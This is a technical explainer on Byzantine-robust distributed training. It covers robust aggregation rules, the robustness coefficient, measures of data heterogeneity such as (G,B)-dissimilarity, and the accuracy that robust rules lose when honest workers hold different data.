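# Why differences between workers' data limit Byzantine-robust distributed training

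## Training one model with workers that may send false updates

Byzantine-robust distributed training means training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may report false results. A central server keeps the model, and the other computers, called workers, each hold part of the data. Each worker computes how the model should change to fit its own data better, and the server combines these results into one update. Engineers divide the work because models and datasets have become too large for single machines. In 2012, Google reportedly used 16,000 processors to train an image classifier (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017, *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*). Privacy is another reason. In federated learning, the workers are phones, hospitals or banks, and the raw data stay with their owners.

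Each added worker is another possible point of failure, because its hardware may be faulty, its data may be corrupt, or its owner may want the training to fail. Researchers call such a worker Byzantine, after a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease on computers that must agree although some of them behave arbitrarily. A Byzantine worker may send anything. In the usual model, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) describe in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, the Byzantine workers may know the whole system and the learning algorithm, and they may coordinate their messages. The server is reliable but does not know which workers are Byzantine. Of the n workers, f are Byzantine, and f/n is the Byzantine fraction.

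In this model, the same f workers are Byzantine throughout training. If the set could change every round, convergence would be impossible even with identical data on every worker, as Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*.

### One round of training

A model is a long list of numbers, its parameters, written θ. Worker i has a loss function $L_i(\theta)$, the average error of the model on that worker's own examples. The gradient $\nabla L_i(\theta)$ is the vector that points in the direction in which this loss rises fastest, so a small step the opposite way lowers it. Distributed gradient descent repeats the following round, given here in the version of Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Fixing by Mixing*:

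1. The server sends the current model $\theta_{t-1}$ to all workers.
2. Each honest worker computes its gradient $g_i = \nabla L_i(\theta_{t-1})$ and returns it. A Byzantine worker may return any vector.
3. The server applies an aggregation rule F, a function that turns the n received vectors into one: $R_t = F(g_1, \dots, g_n)$.
4. The server takes a step, $\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \gamma R_t$, where the learning rate γ sets the length of the step.

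In ordinary training, F is the mean. If a worker sends nothing, the server can treat its update as a zero vector, as Blanchard and colleagues assume.

Nobody can vouch for the data of a Byzantine worker, so the goal of training leaves those data out. With H for the set of honest workers, the server should minimize the honest loss

$$L_H(\theta) = \frac{1}{n-f} \sum_{i \in H} L_i(\theta).$$

The server cannot evaluate this function, because it does not know H.

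Neural networks have nonconvex losses, which can have many local minima of different depths. Finding the lowest is NP-hard in general, and no known method does it efficiently in every case. The usual target is therefore a stationary point, a model at which the gradient of the honest loss is zero. It may be a poor local minimum or a saddle point, but gradient descent can reach it and theorists can check it. The squared length of the gradient at the final model, $\|\nabla L_H(\hat\theta)\|^2$, measures how far training falls short of this target. Allouah and colleagues call an algorithm (f, ε)-Byzantine resilient if this quantity is at most ε whatever the f Byzantine workers send. No algorithm can guarantee any finite ε in general once f reaches n/2, because the Byzantine workers are then numerous enough to pass for the honest ones, so everything that follows assumes f < n/2.

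### Why the mean fails

Suppose three honest workers send the numbers 1, 2 and 3, and an attacker who controls a fourth worker wants the mean to be 100. The fourth worker sends 4 × 100 − (1 + 2 + 3) = 394, and the server computes

$$\frac{1 + 2 + 3 + 394}{4} = 100.$$

The same subtraction works for vectors of any length and any target. Blanchard and colleagues prove this for every weighted sum with fixed nonzero weights, so unequal weights don't prevent the attack. The server would have to give the Byzantine worker a weight of zero, which requires identifying that worker first.

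Yin and colleagues note that a few workers can do significant damage by sending false messages of moderate size, which are hard to detect. A filter for extreme values would catch 394 among 1, 2 and 3 but could miss these messages, so the server needs a rule that limits the influence of any small group of vectors.

### Five robust aggregation rules

Five rules recur in this literature, and one example can illustrate them all. Four honest workers send 0, 1, 2 and 9, whose mean is 3, and one Byzantine worker sends −10. The plain mean of all five numbers is 0.4.

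The coordinate-wise median treats each coordinate k of the vectors separately and takes the middle value:

$$[F(x_1, \dots, x_n)]_k = \text{median}([x_1]_k, \dots, [x_n]_k).$$

In the example it returns 1.

The trimmed mean also works coordinate by coordinate. It sorts the values, drops the f largest and the f smallest, and averages the rest. If $a_1 \le a_2 \le \dots \le a_n$ are the sorted values in one coordinate, the result in that coordinate is

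$$\frac{a_{f+1} + a_{f+2} + \dots + a_{n-f}}{n-2f}.$$

With f = 1 the rule drops −10 and 9 and returns (0 + 1 + 2)/3 = 1.

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the received vectors:

$$F(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \arg\min_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|y - x_i\|.$$

The mean minimizes the sum of squared distances, so a remote vector pulls it harder than a near one. The geometric median minimizes the sum of unsquared distances, so every vector pulls it with equal force at any distance. For single numbers it is the ordinary median, which is 1 in this example. For longer vectors it has no closed formula, so the server approximates it iteratively.

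Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced, selects one of the received vectors, the one that lies closest to its neighbors. It gives each vector a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \|x_i - x_j\|^2,$$

where $N_i$ holds the n − f − 2 other vectors nearest to $x_i$, and returns the vector with the lowest score. In the example each number has two neighbors. The number 1 scores 1 + 1 = 2, while 0 and 2 score 5 each, so Krum returns 1. Details of this kind matter more than one would like: Allouah and colleagues count one neighbor more, and on the same five numbers their version returns 2.

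Centered clipping, from Karimireddy and colleagues, starts from a guess v, normally the aggregate of the previous round, and moves it by the average of the workers' differences from v, after shortening every difference longer than a radius τ:

$$v \leftarrow v + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v) \min\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\|x_i - v\|}\right).$$

No worker can then move the result by more than τ/n in one step. With v = 0 and τ = 4, the five contributions are −4, 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the new value is 0.6. The rule takes little computation, and the amount grows in proportion to n, while Krum's grows with n squared. However, the rule's output depends on the starting guess and the radius.

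All five rules reduce the effect of the −10, but none comes near the honest mean of 3. The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median would not change if the honest 9 were 900. The five numbers alone give no way to tell whether −10 or 9 is the false one.

### The robustness coefficient

To compare rules one needs a number for how far a rule can stray. Allouah and colleagues proposed to bound a rule's squared error by a multiple of the variance of the honest vectors, and Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026), in *Byzantine Machine Learning*, turned the smallest such multiple into a definition. The robustness coefficient κ (kappa) of a rule F is the largest value of

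$$\frac{\|F(x_1, \dots, x_n) - m_S\|^2}{V_S}$$

over all possible inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and all sets S of n − f workers that might be the honest ones. Here $m_S$ is the mean of the vectors in S, and $V_S$ is the average of $\|x_i - m_S\|^2$ over the workers i in S. The numerator is the squared error of the rule and the denominator is the variance of the honest vectors.

In the example above, the median is 1 and the honest mean is 3, so the squared error is 4. The honest variance is (9 + 4 + 1 + 36)/4 = 12.5, which gives a ratio of 0.32. But the definition also covers the case in which −10 is honest and 9 is false. The honest mean is then −1.75, the squared error is about 7.56 and the variance is about 23.19, which gives a ratio of about 0.326. So κ is at least 0.326 for the median with n = 5 and f = 1.

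A still simpler input gives a bound for every rule. Suppose four workers send 0, one sends 1, and one of the five is Byzantine. The four zeros may be the honest vectors. Their variance is then zero, so a rule with finite κ must return exactly 0. But the 1 may instead come from an honest worker and one of the zeros from the Byzantine worker. The honest mean is then 1/4, the squared error is 1/16 and the variance is 3/16, so κ must be at least the ratio of error to variance, 1/3. The same calculation for general n and f gives κ ≥ f/(n − 2f), the lower bound that Bareilles and colleagues state for all robust rules. The coefficient κ can be small when few workers are Byzantine, but it is never zero while f is at least 1, and it is infinite for the plain mean.

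In each round, the server's squared error is at most κ times the variance of the honest vectors, so the damage an attacker can do depends on how much those vectors differ. If the honest workers all sent the same vector, a rule with finite κ would recover it exactly despite any false messages.

### Batch noise and data heterogeneity

Honest gradients differ for two reasons, and only one of them goes away with patience.

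Computing a gradient over all of a worker's data in every round is expensive, so in practice each worker uses a small random batch. Its gradient is right on average but noisy. The usual assumption is that the expected squared distance between the batch gradient and the worker's exact gradient is at most σ², the within-worker noise. A batch ten times larger cuts this variance to a tenth. Time works as well as batch size. With momentum, each worker sends a running average of its gradients,

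$$m_i \leftarrow \beta m_i + (1-\beta) g_i,$$

which covers roughly the last 1/(1 − β) rounds. The noise of different rounds is independent, so much of it cancels.

Data heterogeneity means that the honest workers' data come from different distributions, so their exact gradients differ at the same model. For example, a children's hospital and a veterans' hospital would send different gradients even if both used every record they have. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (Toso, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) derives this difference for linear regression. Worker i's data follow a linear model with true parameter $\theta_i^*$, plus random error, and with standardized inputs the worker's exact gradient is $2(\theta - \theta_i^*)$. The gradients of workers i and j therefore differ by $2(\theta_j^* - \theta_i^*)$ throughout training, whatever the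 current model. More samples per worker shrink the part of the disagreement that comes from random error, in proportion to one over the number of samples, but don't change the distance between the true parameters.

If every honest worker has independent noise of variance σ², the two sources simply add up. With h = n − f honest workers, the expected variance of the vectors they send is

$$\frac{1}{h} \sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{h}\right)\sigma^2.$$

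The first term is the heterogeneity, which theorists usually bound with a condition called (G,B)-dissimilarity. Larger batches reduce only the second term, the noise. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, point out that when data is split by class, a larger batch doesn't make the workers' gradients more similar. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD*, varied noise and heterogeneity separately while training a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that momentum compensated only for the noise.

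### How experiments make the data differ

Public datasets such as MNIST come as a single collection, so experimenters have to create the heterogeneity themselves. The crudest way is to sort the examples by class and deal them out in blocks, so that a worker may hold only threes and sevens. Hsu, Qi and Brown (2019), in *Measuring the Effects of Non-Identical Data Distribution for Federated Visual Classification*, considered such splits somewhat unrealistic and wanted to vary the differences between workers gradually. They gave each worker its own random mix of classes, drawn from a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over lists of shares that add up to one. Its concentration parameter α controls how much the workers differ, from a single class per worker as α approaches zero to the same mix for all workers as α grows without limit. Hsu and colleagues tried eight values of α on CIFAR-10,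 a set of 60,000 small images in ten classes, with 100 workers holding 500 training images each.

Dirichlet splits are now common. Allouah and colleagues call α = 0.1 extreme, α = 1 moderate and α = 10 low heterogeneity, and Ruan and colleagues use 0.1 and 10 for their high and low settings. *ByzFL* (González, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2025) describes a software library of the same name for such experiments. The library offers Dirichlet splits and gamma-similarity, which spreads a share γ of the data evenly at random across workers and distributes the rest sorted by class.

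Values of α are not always comparable between papers, because the formula varies. Hsu and colleagues divide α among the classes, so that the parameters of the distribution add up to α. *Rethinking LoRA for Data Heterogeneous Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on adapting models across many data owners, gives every class the full α and treats α = 0.5 as severe heterogeneity. With ten classes and α = 0.5, the average probability that two random examples from one worker belong to the same class is 0.70 under the formula of Hsu and colleagues and 0.25 under the second formula. It would be 0.10 if every worker had the same even mix of classes.

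When some workers may send false updates and the honest workers' data differ, the server cannot tell an unusual honest update from a false one, so in general no algorithm is guaranteed to reach a stationary point of the honest workers' loss. The remaining error grows with the fraction of Byzantine workers and with the differences between the honest workers' data, and longer training or larger batches do not remove it.

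## Measuring how much honest workers' data differ

No method can guarantee a limit on the error unless something limits the differences between honest workers. Suppose three workers, one of them Byzantine, train a model with a single parameter θ. Two workers report the gradients of the loss θ²/2, which is lowest at 0, and the third reports the gradients of (θ − D)²/2, which is lowest at D. If the third worker is Byzantine, the best θ is 0. If it is honest and one of the other two is Byzantine, the best θ is D/2. The server receives the same messages either way, so in one of the two cases its answer is off by at least D/4, and this error can be arbitrarily large if D can.

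Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) also conclude in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* that a bounded error requires some similarity among the honest losses. Early papers assumed that all workers draw their data from one distribution. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) replaced that assumption with a limit on the differences between gradients, so its results hold for any datasets that meet the limit.

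### One limit for every model

The simplest condition is G-dissimilarity. It requires a single number G such that, at every model θ,

$$\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2.$$

The left side is the variance of the honest workers' exact gradients, with no batch noise in it. Many papers write ζ instead of G.

Some problems satisfy this condition. In Toso and colleagues' linear regression, the gap between two workers' gradients never changes, and G² can be four times the variance of the workers' true parameters. This works only because the inputs are standardized, which gives every worker's loss the same curvature.

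Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, use two data points to show how the condition fails when the curvatures differ. Two honest workers, with no Byzantine worker present, fit a line through the origin with the squared loss (θx − y)²/2. Worker 1 holds the point x = 1, y = 0, so its loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. Worker 2 holds x = 0, y = 1, so its loss is 1/2 for every θ and its gradient is 0. The mean gradient is θ/2, each worker's gradient is |θ|/2 away from it, and the variance is θ²/4. For any G, a model with |θ| > 2G therefore violates the condition.

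Allouah and colleagues used robust training to fit a least-squares regression, one of the most basic tasks in machine learning. Seven honest workers each held one data point, and three Byzantine workers tried four different attacks. Training succeeded, although no theory based on G-dissimilarity covered the task.

### A limit that grows with the gradient

In the two-worker example the disagreement becomes large only where the honest gradient is large too. (G,B)-dissimilarity makes room for this. It requires that, at every θ,

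$$\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2 \le G^2 + B^2 \|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2.$$

In the example, the squared mean gradient and the variance are both θ²/4, so G = 0 and B = 1 satisfy the condition with equality at every model. The condition comes from *SCAFFOLD* (2019), a paper on federated learning without Byzantine workers.

At a stationary point of the honest loss, the B term is zero, so G alone bounds the disagreement there. B limits how fast the disagreement can grow as the honest gradient grows. Ruan and colleagues describe G as the discrepancy between the minimizers of the local and global losses, and B as the difference in scale between local and global gradients. G sets the error floor, while a larger B lowers the largest fraction of Byzantine workers that any algorithm can tolerate.

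The condition reduces to G-dissimilarity when B = 0. When G = 0, every stationary point of the honest loss must also be a stationary point of each honest worker's loss, and exact convergence is possible if few enough workers are Byzantine.

Constants from different papers are not always directly comparable, because the papers may bound different quantities. *SCAFFOLD* bounds the mean squared length of the local gradients instead of their variance. The two forms are equivalent, but B² in the variance form becomes 1 + B² in *SCAFFOLD*'s form, so workers with identical data have B = 0 in the variance form and B = 1 in *SCAFFOLD*'s. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* (2018) uses an earlier measure with a single constant B, whose minimum is also 1. This B exceeds 1 even when all workers sample from the same distribution, because finite samples differ.

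### G and B come in pairs

A dataset does not have one G and one B. To see this, change worker 2's point to x = 2, y = 2. Its gradient becomes 4θ − 4, while worker 1's is still θ. The honest loss is now lowest at θ = 0.8, where the two gradients are 0.8 and −0.8 and their variance is 0.64. If g is the mean gradient at some model, the variance there is (3g − 4)²/25. For each G², one can then solve for the smallest B² that makes the condition hold everywhere:

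| G² | Smallest valid B² |
|---|---|
| 0.64 | none |
| 0.72 | 3.24 |
| 1.28 | 0.72 |
| 4.00 | 0.43 |

If G² equals the variance at the minimum, no finite B works. If G² is slightly larger, B² must be large. Raising G² further lowers the B² required, but B² must stay above 0.36 because the variance approaches 0.36 times the squared mean gradient far from the minimum. An analyst can therefore trade some tolerance of Byzantine workers for a lower error floor, or the reverse, by choosing a different pair of G and B for the same data.

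### Deriving the constants from the losses

For convex problems, Allouah and colleagues derive a valid pair from two standard properties. A loss is M-smooth if its gradient changes by at most M times the distance between two models, so M limits the curvature from above. (Most papers write L for this constant.) A loss satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant μ > 0 if, at every θ,

$$2\mu \left( L_H(\theta) - \min L_H \right) \le \|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2.$$

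Under this condition, the gradient can't be small where the loss is far above the minimum, so every stationary point is a global minimum. Strongly convex losses satisfy it, as do some others, such as least-squares losses that are flat in some directions.

Suppose the honest loss is smooth and satisfies this condition, and has its minimum at θ\*. Suppose also that each honest worker's loss is convex and smooth with constant at most $M_{\max}$. The proposition then states that (G,B)-dissimilarity holds with

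$$G^2 = \frac{2}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(\theta_*)\|^2, \qquad B^2 = \frac{2M_{\max}}{\mu} - 1.$$

The proof takes four steps.

1. The variance of the gradients equals their mean squared length minus the squared length of their mean.
2. Each local gradient is the gradient at θ\* plus the change since θ\*. Its squared length is therefore at most $2\|\nabla L_i(\theta_*)\|^2 + 2\|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_i(\theta_*)\|^2$. Averaged over workers, the first part is G².
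3. For a convex and smooth loss, the squared change of the gradient is at most $2M_{\max}$ times the amount by which the loss exceeds its tangent at θ\*. The tangents' slopes average to zero over the honest workers, because θ\* minimizes the honest loss. The average squared change is therefore at most $2M_{\max}(L_H(\theta) - L_H(\theta_*))$.
4. The Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition turns this loss gap into at most $(M_{\max}/\mu)\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|^2$. Doubling it, as step 2 requires, and subtracting the squared mean from step 1 gives B².

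The ratio $M_{\max}/\mu$ enters only in the last step. *SCAFFOLD* gives a variant for convex losses that doesn't need this step, because it lets the disagreement grow with the loss gap instead of the gradient. All smooth convex losses satisfy this variant with B² = 2, however badly conditioned they are.

The proposition's G² is nearly the smallest possible. At θ = θ\*, the honest gradient is zero, so the condition requires G² to be at least the variance at the minimum, whatever the value of B. The proposition's G² is exactly twice that variance.

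The proposition can give a much larger B² than necessary. In the original two-worker example, $M_{\max}$ = 1 and μ = 1/2, so it gives B² = 3, although 1 is enough. In the modified example, it gives G² = 1.28 and B² = 2.2, although the table shows that B² = 0.72 is enough for that G². Even when workers have identical data, the proposition's B² is at least 1, because $M_{\max}$ is never smaller than μ.

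Gaucher and colleagues derive a different B from the differences in curvature. If the second-derivative matrices of any two honest workers' losses differ by at most Δ at every model, and the honest loss is strongly convex with constant μ, then G² is the same and B² = 2Δ²/μ². B is therefore 0 when workers have equal curvature, as it should be. The formula is worse than that of Allouah and colleagues when curvatures differ greatly, as in the original two-worker example, where it gives B² = 8. It is most useful when workers hold large samples from the same distribution, because the difference in curvature then shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the sample size.

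Both derivations assume convex local losses, which neural networks do not have. For them, (G,B)-dissimilarity remains an assumption.

### Different data can have the same minimum

Both constants describe gradients, and the same model may still be best for workers with very different data. In the original two-worker example, the datasets have nothing in common, yet θ = 0 minimizes both losses and G is zero. The same happens in any regression without noise in which one true relation produced all the data. If the same formula links dose to response in a children's hospital and a veterans' hospital, its parameters minimize both losses. If the true relation differs between the hospitals, a shared model is a compromise, and the two hospitals' gradients there point in different directions.

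How much honest workers' gradients differ depends on the model as well as the data. A model with enough parameters may fit every honest worker's examples perfectly, and all local gradients then vanish at the same point. Ruan and colleagues give this case, known as over-parameterization, as a reason to reject G-dissimilarity, which counts such benign differences as harmful. A smaller model trained on the same data may have a large G. A data split such as "Dirichlet with α = 0.1" therefore does not determine G or B.

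One can also measure disagreement without gradients. *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) lists several alternatives, including the minimum of the average loss minus the average of the workers' individual minimum losses. This gap is zero in the original two-worker example, where both terms are 1/4. It is 0.2 in the modified example, where each worker could reach zero loss alone but the best shared model has an average loss of 0.2.

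### Estimating G and B

Finding the tightest constants would mean searching every possible model, so Allouah and colleagues used a heuristic. They trained a logistic regression model on MNIST with ten honest workers, each holding images of a single digit, and no Byzantine workers, which gave them an approximate optimum θ\*. They then chose a distant model, with every parameter equal to 10,000, and took 101 evenly spaced models on the line between the two. At each one, they computed the variance of the honest workers' gradients and the squared length of their mean.

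The largest variance on the line is the estimate of G² for the uniform condition. For (G,B)-dissimilarity they tried 100 values of B², computed for each the smallest G² that satisfies the condition at all 101 models,

$$G_B^2 = \max_t \left[ \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(\theta_t) - \nabla L_H(\theta_t)\|^2 - B^2 \|\nabla L_H(\theta_t)\|^2 \right],$$

and kept the pair with the lowest theoretical error. They repeated this for one to nine Byzantine workers. The error bound from the uniform condition was extremely large by comparison, and they call such bounds vacuous for practical purposes.

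The search range for B² starts at zero, where the two conditions coincide, so (G,B)-dissimilarity could not have done worse in this comparison, and the informative result is the size of the gap. A finite uniform G exists for this task because logistic regression has bounded gradients when pixel values are bounded. But that G must be large enough to bound the disagreement at the model where the single-digit workers disagree most, even if that model is far from the optimum. Where the honest gradient is also large, the B term accounts for much of the disagreement, so G can be far smaller.

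The estimates are rough. They come from 101 models on one line through a space of hundreds of dimensions, and the maximum over those models can be lower than the maximum over all models, but not higher. The far end of the line is arbitrary. The chosen pair also changes with the number of Byzantine workers, because it is selected to minimize an error bound that depends on that number.

Least-squares regression needs less guesswork because θ\* has a closed-form solution and the curvature constants of the honest loss are the largest and smallest eigenvalues of a matrix computed from the inputs. Someone with all the honest workers' data could calculate θ\* and these constants, but nobody has all of that data in federated learning.

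Other researchers have measured disagreement during training. *Federated Optimization in Heterogeneous Networks* found that lower dissimilarity accompanied better convergence on real and synthetic datasets. It also argues that dissimilarity should stay bounded in practice, because nobody would fit one model to completely unrelated datasets. This is a reasonable argument that some bound exists, but it doesn't give the bound's size. *SCAFFOLD under Hessian Similarity* (2026) measured how differently workers' gradients change when the model's parameters change, using 256 training examples per worker. The paper warns that such measurements neither prove that its similarity assumptions hold for a neural network nor determine the constants in its convergence rates.

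### Which condition recent papers use

Researchers have not settled on one condition. Gaucher and colleagues (2026) and Ruan and colleagues (2026) use (G,B)-dissimilarity. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (Shi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) keeps the stricter G-dissimilarity, citing its wide use in distributed optimization. The paper proves lower bounds on the error and guarantees for new algorithms. The lower bounds also hold under (G,B)-dissimilarity, because a hard problem that satisfies the stricter condition also satisfies the looser one. The guarantees do not extend to the looser condition, so they do not cover the two-worker regression.

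Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026), in *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, use a version without squares. Muon is an optimizer that orthogonalizes the update to each weight matrix, so that the update is equally strong in every direction it affects. Their analysis therefore measures gradients in a matching norm, written $\|\cdot\|_*$, which for a matrix is the sum of its singular values. The condition is

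$$\frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{i \in H} \|\nabla L_i(\theta) - \nabla L_H(\theta)\|_* \le G + B\|\nabla L_H(\theta)\|_*.$$

Statisticians call an average of plain distances a first moment and an average of squared distances a second moment. If both conditions use the same norm, the second-moment condition implies the first-moment condition with the same G and B, because an average distance never exceeds the square root of the average squared distance. The reverse is not true, because squaring gives a single distant worker more weight, by a factor of up to the number of honest workers.

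The weaker assumption about the data requires a stricter limit on B. The main theorem for nonconvex losses requires 4aB < 1, where a is the aggregation rule's largest error divided by the average distance between honest vectors. Malinovsky and colleagues note that a is at least 1/2 in the worst case in this setting. B must then be below 1/2, which excludes the two-worker example, where B is 1 under this assumption too. They derive separate guarantees under a squared condition.

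### Constants that the server cannot check

All these conditions share a weakness. They must hold at every model, and they concern only the honest workers, whom the server cannot identify.

If every honest worker sent its exact gradient at a single model, the server could compute the variance within every group of n − f workers. One of these groups consists of the honest workers, so the smallest variance is a lower limit on theirs and the largest is an upper limit. But a Byzantine worker can make the upper limit arbitrarily high by sending a huge vector. The server can therefore sometimes prove that the honest workers' gradients differ a lot, but it cannot count on proving that they are similar. It also gets no information about how much they differ at models that training has not reached.

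An operator can run robust gradient descent without knowing G or B, because the algorithm needs f and a learning rate but uses neither constant. Without them, though, the operator can't tell which guarantee applies, or whether B is so large that none does.

The convergence proofs apply the inequality only at the models that training visits, so requiring it for every model is stronger than necessary. In the two-worker example, G = R/2 is enough if θ never leaves the interval from −R to R. However, the attacker influences which models training visits, so a proof has to show that the model stays in a bounded region. Malinovsky and colleagues can show this for a variant of their algorithm with weight decay, which shrinks the parameters slightly in every step. Within a bounded region, raising G always allows a lower B. Malinovsky and colleagues caution that this may be impossible on an unbounded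 space, and that assuming finite constants there is a real restriction.

*Byzantine-Robust and Differentially Private Federated Optimization under Weaker Assumptions* (2026) offers an alternative to the uniform condition, limiting the disagreement only at the starting model rather than at every model. Some finite constant always satisfies this weaker condition, because the distances between a finite number of gradients at one model are finite. The constant still enters the convergence bounds, so large differences between workers weaken the guarantee.

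Toso and colleagues object to researchers fixing G and B in advance without relating them to anything measurable, and derive both for regression. In their linear model, G² combines the spread of the workers' true parameters with the random error in their data. B² comes only from sampling, because each worker's batch gives a slightly different estimate of the curvature. B² is inversely proportional to the batch size, up to logarithmic factors, so a large enough fresh batch in every round can make B as small as the analysis requires.

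This result depends on every honest worker having the same standardized inputs on average. This assumption rules out the lasting differences in curvature that make B positive in the two-worker example. In that example, worker 2's only input is zero, which rescaling cannot standardize, and B stays at 1 no matter how many copies of its data point worker 2 collects.

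## Errors that robust averaging makes with no attacker present

A rule that limits the influence of unusual vectors does so whether they come from attackers or from honest workers. It can therefore give a wrong answer when honest workers hold different data, even if nobody is attacking. Karimireddy and colleagues illustrate this with workers that hold the numbers −1 and +1 alternately. If five workers hold −1, +1, −1, +1 and −1, the mean is −0.2, but the median is −1, the same as it would be without the two workers holding +1.

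Adding workers doesn't reduce the median's error. If 51 of 101 workers hold −1 and 50 hold +1, the mean is about −0.01 and the median is still −1. If one worker switches from −1 to +1, the mean moves by about 0.02 and the median jumps to +1.

The error carries over to training. Let worker i have the loss $(\theta - a_i)^2/2$, where $a_i$ is its number. If three workers have −1 and two have 1, the honest loss is lowest at θ = −0.2. The three send the gradient θ + 1 and the two send θ − 1, so the median gradient is θ + 1 in every round. Training converges to θ = −1, the best model for the three workers with −1. The gradient of the honest loss there is −0.8, and more rounds will not bring it closer to zero.

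### Why the rules return the majority's value

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to the workers' vectors. In this example it is −1, because a step toward −1 from anywhere between −1 and +1 shortens three of the distances and lengthens the other two by the same amount each. In any dimension, if more than half of the workers send the same vector, the geometric median is that vector.

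Krum, set to tolerate one Byzantine worker, scores each number by the sum of its squared distances to its two nearest neighbors and returns the number with the lowest score. Each −1 has two identical neighbors and scores 0. Each +1 has one identical neighbor and one at a squared distance of 4, so it scores 4, and Krum returns −1. Krum also has a problem when there is no clear majority, because it always returns one worker's vector, and if the workers' data differ enough, no single worker represents the whole dataset. Karimireddy and colleagues conclude that a rule must choose each honest worker about equally often, rather than only ensure that the chosen worker is honest.

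The coordinate-wise median depends only on the middle value in each coordinate, which can stop a classifier from learning a class that few workers hold. A typical classifier has a bias parameter for each class, which is added to that class's score for every input. With the standard cross-entropy loss, a worker's gradient for the bias of class c is the average probability that the model gives to class c, minus the share of class c in the worker's batch. For a worker with no examples of class c, this gradient is positive, so a step against it lowers the bias. If more than half of the workers have no such examples, the median is positive in every round and the bias keeps falling, however negative the other workers' gradients are.

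### Handwritten digits with twenty honest workers

Karimireddy and colleagues tested the rules on MNIST with 20 workers and no attackers. They made the dataset imbalanced, so that each successive class had only a fraction of the examples of the class before. They then compared workers that drew from the same distribution with workers that held different data. The test accuracies, in percent, were:

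| Rule | Same distribution | Different data |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 98.79 | 98.75 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 |
| Centered clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 |

The classes were imbalanced in both columns, so imbalance alone does not explain the losses. Models trained with the mean learned the rare digits in both cases, while those trained with Krum or either of the two medians learned them only when every worker had some examples.

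According to Karimireddy and colleagues, an accuracy of 80 or 90% corresponds to learning only the two or three most common of the ten digits, so the failure was worse than the accuracy suggests. Such a model would score 20 or 30% on a test set with equal numbers of each digit, so the test set must have been imbalanced too. If each class were half as large as the one before, for example, the two largest would make up 75% of the images and the three largest 88%. The coordinate-wise median's accuracy varied by only 0.05 points either way, compared with 4.75 for Krum.

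Larger batches solve a similar problem when all workers draw from the same distribution. If each worker computes its gradient from a single image, most gradients come from common digits, and a median can lose the gradients from rare ones. With a larger batch, every worker has nearly the same mix of digits, so the gradients agree. But when the data are split by class, larger batches leave the gradients as different as before, and accuracy stays low. Karimireddy and colleagues instead proposed bucketing, which averages random groups of workers' vectors before applying the robust aggregation rule.

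### The cost of tolerating attackers who are absent

The trimmed mean can be closer to the mean or to the median, depending on how many values it drops. On the five numbers above, it returns −0.2 if the server expects no Byzantine workers, −0.33 if it expects one and −1 if it expects two. We write $\hat f$ for the number of Byzantine workers that a rule can tolerate, since the number the server expects can differ from the true number $f$.

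Yang, Shi and Li (2025), in *On the Tension between Byzantine Robustness and No-Attack Accuracy in Distributed Learning*, proved that some such cost is unavoidable. When all n workers are honest, the largest ratio of a rule's squared error to the variance of the workers' vectors is at least

$$\frac{\hat f}{n - \hat f}.$$

Chen, Zhang and Huang (2025) prove a more general result in *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning*. Suppose $n - \hat f$ workers send 0 and $\hat f$ workers send 1. As in the lower bound on κ, a rule with a finite robustness coefficient must return exactly 0, because those that sent 0 may be the only honest workers. But if every worker is honest, the correct answer is the mean, $\hat f/n$. The rule's squared error is then $\hat f^2/n^2$ and the variance is $\hat f(n - \hat f)/n^2$. Dividing the squared error by the variance gives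 the bound, $\hat f/(n - \hat f)$.

With 20 workers, the bound is 0.11 for a rule that tolerates two Byzantine workers and 0.82 for one that tolerates nine, the most that any rule can. Chen and colleagues list the coefficients of common rules when nobody attacks. The trimmed mean's coefficient equals the bound, so it falls as the server lowers $\hat f$. The coordinate-wise median has no such setting, and its coefficient is always that of a rule with the highest possible tolerance, which is 0.82 for 20 workers. The geometric median's coefficient is 1. In the five-worker example, the median's squared error is 0.64 and the variance is 0.96. Their ratio is 2/3, which equals the bound for a rule that tolerates two Byzantine workers out of five, so this example is the worst case for the median.

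The result is compatible with a criterion that Karimireddy and colleagues proposed, under which a robust rule must return the exact average when no worker is Byzantine. A rule can meet that criterion by taking the Byzantine fraction as an input and using the mean when the fraction is zero. The bound of Yang and colleagues applies to a server that does not know the fraction is zero and has to be prepared for $\hat f$ attackers.

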